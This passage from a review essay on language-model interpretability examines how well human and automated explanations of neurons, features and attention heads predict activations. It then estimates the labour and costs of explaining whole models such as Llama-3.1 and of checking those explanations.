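About 6% of these apparently well-explained features are therefore patchy, and no short label would make them predictable. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, including rare ones and those that needed a long context. They also found that adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general. A test that uses only the label therefore cannot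 distinguish a patchy feature from a label that is too broad.

### Doctors predicting activations

In all these studies, either a language model or one researcher judged whether a text fitted an explanation. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, gave this task to five medical experts. The two researchers, who work at the French health-technology company Doctolib, study systems that find medical passages to answer a question. Such a system turns each passage into one vector, and they trained an SAE on those vectors, so each feature has one activation per passage rather than one per token. A small medical language model then described the features.

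Each expert read 30 passages, each with the description of one feature, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to be active. The average of the five experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature was active, and it correctly classified 27 of the 30 passages. In the other three, the experts missed an active feature. The feature was active in 15 passages, so precision was 1.00 and recall was 0.80, much better than for the explanations in Huang and colleagues' test.

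These 30 features were among the best, because Bouchacourt and Brison chose them at random from the 60 that had scored highest on an automatic test of the same kind. When a language model made the predictions for a broader set of features, the average correlation was only 0.44 on the type of text that the descriptions came from, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections. The doctors had much easier features, so these results don't show that doctors predict twice as well as the model.

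The passages were probably easy as well. In the automatic test, which the experts' task followed, a feature counted as active only if it was among the 20 strongest on that passage, and as inactive only if it was at zero. This excluded borderline cases, and nobody looked for near misses, such as a passage on bone cancer for a feature about bone grafts. With 30 passages, the true accuracy could be from about 74% to 97%. The study is good evidence that people can use a good automated description to predict what a feature does, but it doesn't show how many automated descriptions are good.

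### Have human explanations faced these tests?

Some explanations of attention heads have been tested on new inputs or by intervention. McDougall and colleagues tested their explanation of head L10H7 harder than the others discussed here were tested, but it was their own explanation and covered only one head. Haklay and colleagues tried some other published labels on new examples, and several did poorly.

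Researchers have tested explanations of neurons much less in these ways. The students in Geva and colleagues' study never tried the patterns they identified on new sentences. Choi and colleagues tested their expert's explanations on new excerpts, but most of these were among the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly.

The study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues comes closest, because it compared patterns across several collections of text. The researchers also measured how far patterns carry over between collections, without relying on human readers. They sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This held for 23 to 30% of word-unit pairs in a single collection, but for 1.9% in all four. A person who reads one collection will therefore see many regularities,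 most of them specific to that collection.

Nobody seems to have tested human explanations of MLP neurons the way Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's, so their figures of 0.64 and 0.50 are no evidence that people would do better. I suspect that people given only the same few excerpts would make many of the same mistakes, since the excerpts for the "days of the week" neuron probably contained no sentence about Facebook. People who tried sentences of their own might avoid some of these mistakes, but GPT-4 also improved when it could revise its explanations that way.

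A test of precision would not be difficult to run on the descriptions from the 2024 contest between an expert and GPT-4o-mini. Both sets of descriptions for the 100 neurons already exist, and 20 sentences for each description would make 4,000. A language model could write them in minutes, and the researchers would have to pay human raters only for the doubtful cases. They would also need to choose the threshold at which a neuron counts as "active".

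## The labour and money needed to cover a whole model

The 2024 contest between an expert and GPT-4o-mini also seems to be the only study that records how long a person takes to explain a neuron. Choi and colleagues report that their expert spent six hours describing one direction of activation for each of 100 neurons, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. This section's totals for human work on neurons are all extrapolated from that rate, so their reliability is limited by the small sample of one person working for six hours.

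A GPT-2 neuron needs one explanation, because its activation function flattens negative values to about zero, while a Llama neuron needs two. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and wages of $25 an hour for a student or contractor and $100 an hour for a researcher, including overheads. One explanation costs $1.50 at the lower wage and $6 at the higher.

| Model | Explanations | Hours | Person-years | Cost at $25 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
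|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 2,212 | 1.1 | $55,000 | $221,000 |
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 18,432 | 9.2 | $461,000 | $1.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 917,504 | 55,050 | 27.5 | $1.4 million | $5.5 million |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4,587,520 | 275,251 | 138 | $6.9 million | $27.5 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 13,418,496 | 805,110 | 403 | $20.1 million | $80.5 million |

Describing only one direction of each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take half as long, about 27,500 hours. One person could cover GPT-2 small in just over a year. Covering the 405-billion-parameter Llama would take 400 people a year. A large company could afford that, but no interpretability team has attempted it.

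### What 3.6 minutes leaves out

The rate comes from favourable conditions. The expert was the best of four and could see a draft's score before revising it. At that pace, a full-time worker would explain 133 neurons a day, but most people would probably slow down or become careless.

The six hours also don't include a second reader's time. Annotators in the BERT study often disagreed about whether a set of sentences had any pattern, so a careful project would use two people per neuron and have a way to settle disputes. Polysemantic neurons would take longer too. The students in Geva and colleagues' survey found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, while Choi and colleagues kept only the best of the expert's drafts for each neuron. The expert also didn't have to try new sentences or change the neuron's activation to see what happened to the output.

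If two people explained each neuron at the expert's pace, a fifth of the cases needed a five-minute discussion between them, and someone spent ten minutes testing the agreed explanation on new sentences, each explanation would take 19.2 minutes of work instead of 3.6. These assumptions are guesses, but they aren't extravagant. At that rate, Llama-3.1-8B would need about 294,000 hours of work, or 147 person-years, and cost $7.3 million or $29 million depending on the wage. Testing the neurons' effects on the output would add to these totals.

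### Attention heads at two depths

There is no measured rate for explaining heads, so their totals depend even more on assumptions than those for neurons. The closest precedent for a brief label is Krzyzanowski's survey of GPT-2 small, in which he read ten SAE features per head. If each feature took as long as the Transluce expert spent on a neuron, a head would take 36 minutes. For a deep study, the table uses an assumed figure of one person-month, or about 167 hours.

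| Model | Heads | Brief labels (hours) | Deep studies (person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 86 | 12 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 720 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 614 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 3,072 | 427 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16,128 | 9,677 | 1,344 |

The depth of the explanations affects labour and cost far more than the choice of model does. Brief labels for all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B would cost $15,000 to $61,000, and one person could write them in about four months once someone had trained an SAE on every attention layer. Deep studies of the same heads would cost $4.3 million to $17 million. They would take three times as long as describing every neuron in the model in both directions, although the model has 448 neurons for every head.

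One month per head may be too little. The study of L10H7 probably took a few people a few months. At six person-months per head, Llama-3.1-8B would need 512 person-years. L10H7 was also a convenient choice, because McDougall and colleagues found that it has one main role across the whole training distribution. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several roles. A head with three unrelated roles could need close to three studies.

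Good tools shorten the work more for some heads than for others. Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarises high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, to check whether a head's activations form groups. For a head that helps to measure line width, the plot showed three separate clusters, matching the three behaviours the researchers had already noticed. For a head linked to multiple-choice questions, the plot showed one continuous cloud, and they had to compare features inside the head's weights just to form a hypothesis. They also found that attention patterns are typically harder to read in the middle layers than in the early ones. A project that based its estimates on a few heads in the early layers would probably underestimate the time needed for the rest.

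Experience would reduce the labour, however, because someone who has already explained one induction head will recognise the next one much faster, and a large model has many. Nobody has studied enough heads in one model to say how much time this would save.

### Models built from many experts

Many recent large open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Instead of one wide MLP, a layer has many narrower ones, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model runs quickly because most experts are idle at any given token, but anyone who wants full coverage still has to explain the neurons in all of them. The number of neurons is

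$$N = \text{layers} \times \text{experts per layer} \times \text{neurons per expert}$$

plus the neurons of any ordinary MLP layers the model also has.

A hypothetical but plausible mixture-of-experts model with 60 layers, 256 experts per layer and 2,000 neurons per expert would have 30.7 million neurons, more than four times as many as Llama-3.1-405B. Writing two explanations per neuron, at 3.6 minutes per explanation, would take 3.7 million hours, or about 1,840 person-years. With 128 heads per layer, the model would have 7,680 heads, fewer than half as many as Llama-3.1-405B. Mixtures of experts therefore widen the gap between the labour needed to explain neurons and the labour needed to explain heads.

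Mixture-of-experts models also make it harder to find top-activating examples. If the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert processes one token in 32. Researchers would have to run about 32 times as much text to give each neuron as many tokens as it would process in an ordinary model.

### What machines have cost

The published costs of automated explanations are much lower, but they cover different work and come from different dates. EleutherAI's figures are estimates for a full run, while the other two are amounts researchers spent.

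| Work | Date of prices | Units | Bill | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 25 scored candidates per direction | October 2024 | 458,752 neurons | $21,125 | $0.046 |
| EleutherAI, with Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 1.5 million SAE features | $1,300 | $0.0009 |
| EleutherAI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2024 | 1.5 million SAE features | $8,500 | $0.006 |
| Earlier methods, as EleutherAI estimated them | July 2024 | 1.5 million SAE features | about $200,000 | $0.13 |
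| *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* | 2026 | 1,664 heads | about $150 | $0.09 |

Choi and colleagues spent $21,125 on automated descriptions. Of this, $15,951 paid for GPT-4o-mini to read 50.8 billion tokens and write 595 million, and $5,174 paid for 2,891 hours of GPU time for simulation. Paying people to write the same number of descriptions would have cost 65 times as much at $25 an hour, and 260 times as much at $100 an hour. The automated descriptions scored slightly higher than the expert's on the study's own measure.

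The text bill matches, to the cent, a price of $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million tokens written. About 96% of the money therefore paid for reading. Each of the 23 million candidates required a new prompt of about 2,200 tokens, mostly excerpts, and the model replied with about 26. The total cost is

$$C = n\,k\,(t_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}} + s)$$

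where $n$ is the number of descriptions wanted, $k$ the number of candidates for each, $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ the tokens read and written per candidate, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the prices per token, and $s$ the cost of scoring one candidate. Here $s$ was about $0.00023. In 2023, Neuronpedia paid $0.24 per score, and at that price the scoring alone would have cost $5.5 million.

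The formula can be used to recompute the cost when prices or settings change. With one candidate per direction instead of 25, covering Llama-3.1-8B would have cost $845. With an explainer priced at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the text explanations would have cost $161,000 instead of $16,000. EleutherAI's figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024 imply roughly those prices, as does the cost of the head programs, which used the later Claude Sonnet 4. The price of a mid-sized Claude model therefore doesn't seem to have fallen much between the two projects, though the same money bought a more capable model.

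Explaining every neuron at $0.046 each would cost about $106,000 for Llama-3.1-70B, $309,000 for Llama-3.1-405B and $1.4 million for the hypothetical mixture-of-experts model. These estimates assume that 25 candidates would also be enough for larger models, which might not be true, since OpenAI's scores fell steeply as the subject model grew.

Choi and colleagues' cost figure also leaves out finding the top-activating examples and training the simulators and the explainer. To find the examples, they ran Llama over 10 billion tokens of web text and a million chats. A rough estimate for this step is 500 hours of processor time, or $900 at the hourly price they paid for simulation. It would cost about fifty times as much for Llama-3.1-405B.

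Salaries probably came to much more than the machine bill. If the study's six authors each worked on it for three months at $100 an hour, their time would have cost $300,000, or 14 times as much. Another team could reuse the method without paying to develop it again, whereas human explainers would have to start again with every new model.

EleutherAI's estimates are lower mainly because its pipeline writes one explanation per feature and uses a cheap test. EleutherAI also reports that a single workstation graphics card running a compressed Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters took 3.1 seconds per explanation, compared with the expert's 3.6 minutes. At that speed, one card could generate an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL in 11 days, though scoring them would take longer.

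The $150 for attention heads covers fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, from which the researchers kept one per head. At the same cost per head, the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would cost about $92 and the 16,128 heads of Llama-3.1-405B about $1,450. But the program written for a head was rarely the one that fit it best, so the researchers also had to compare every program written for a model with every head of that model. This took about a million comparisons for the four models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* and would take 260 million for Llama-3.1-405B, because the number grows with the square of the number of heads. A fixed library of programs would avoid most of that growth.

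These programs describe only where a head attends, so they are closer to Krzyzanowski's brief labels than to the study of L10H7. No published figures show what an automated study of that depth would cost.

### Why checking can cost more than writing

By EleutherAI's figures, writing explanations for a million features with GPT-4o mini cost $160. Scoring those explanations, with five excerpts for each, cost $4,700 by simulation, about 29 times as much as writing them, and $125 by detection or fuzzing, which are yes-or-no tests.

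Five excerpts are far fewer than EleutherAI used in its own experiments, which had 70 for detection and 70 for fuzzing. At the listed prices, each test of that size would cost $1,750 per million features, or 11 times as much as writing the explanations. The estimate of $8,500 for 1.5 million features with Claude is close to the listed cost of writing plus one test on five excerpts. Running both tests with 70 excerpts each would raise the estimate to about $110,000. Some of this cost is avoidable, because 725 of the 778 tokens in each test prompt are the same every time, and many services charge less for repeated text.

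Human checking costs even more. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated the cost for neurons in vision models, where an explanation is a concept such as "lizard". The ideal test is to label whether each of 50,000 images contains the concept, then correlate those labels with the neuron's activations. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation, at $0.004 per judgement.

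Labelling a small random sample doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, a random sample of 180 images will usually contain none. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which picks the most informative images more often. The best probability for choosing image $x_i$ is

$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i\,\bar{c}_i|$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar{c}_i$ the concept label, both measured from their averages and divided by their standard deviations. Nobody knows the labels before the study, so a cheap image model guesses them. One draw in five ignores the guesses and picks an image at random, in case the model is wrong. To keep the estimate fair, an image that is 20 times as likely to appear as it would be in a random sample counts for a twentieth as much.

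The other saving comes from how they combine answers. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Suppose that a concept appears in 5% of images and that two of three raters say they see it. A majority vote would count it as present. But with so many errors and so rare a concept, the probability that it is there is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23}{0.05 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 + 0.95 \times 0.23^2 \times 0.77} \approx 0.15$$

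Even when all three raters say yes, the probability is only 0.66. Using these probabilities instead of votes gives the same accuracy with fewer raters.

Oikarinen and colleagues report that importance sampling cuts the number of images about 13-fold and that the new way of combining answers cuts the number of ratings about threefold. Together they lower the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 per explanation. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), claimed a much larger saving, from $108,000 to $720. There, the researchers had measured the raters' error rate, 13%, on only five neurons with clear concepts. The later figures come from ten neurons and are probably more realistic.

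Even after these savings, checking one explanation costs more than the $1.50 a person would charge to write one at $25 an hour, and 94 times as much as an automated description of a Llama neuron. If checking text cost the same as checking images, checking all 917,504 of those descriptions would cost almost $2 million, or $550 million if done exhaustively. Text would probably cost more, because reading an excerpt takes longer than glancing at a picture.

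An expert can check explanations more quickly by reading each one beside a few examples. The experts who sorted SAE features for Kim and colleagues took between 1.1 and 1.4 minutes per feature. At 1.25 minutes each, reviewing every description of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 19,000 hours, a little over a third of the time needed to write them by hand. Reviewers would catch descriptions that plainly don't fit the examples, but not ones that are too broad.

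Machines can also do much of the rating. When the cheap image model did all the labelling, the error was only about 15% higher than in the human study. That result may not carry over to language models, where many explanations depend on context or grammar rather than a visible object.

A project that can't afford to check every description can check a random sample. Rating 1,000 descriptions at $2.16 each would cost about a tenth of what Choi and colleagues spent on their database, and would estimate the share of good descriptions to within about three percentage points. It would not show which of the unrated descriptions are good, so a researcher who wants to rely on particular descriptions has to check those. There may not be many of them. Rating one description for each of 50 neurons involved in a behaviour would cost $108.
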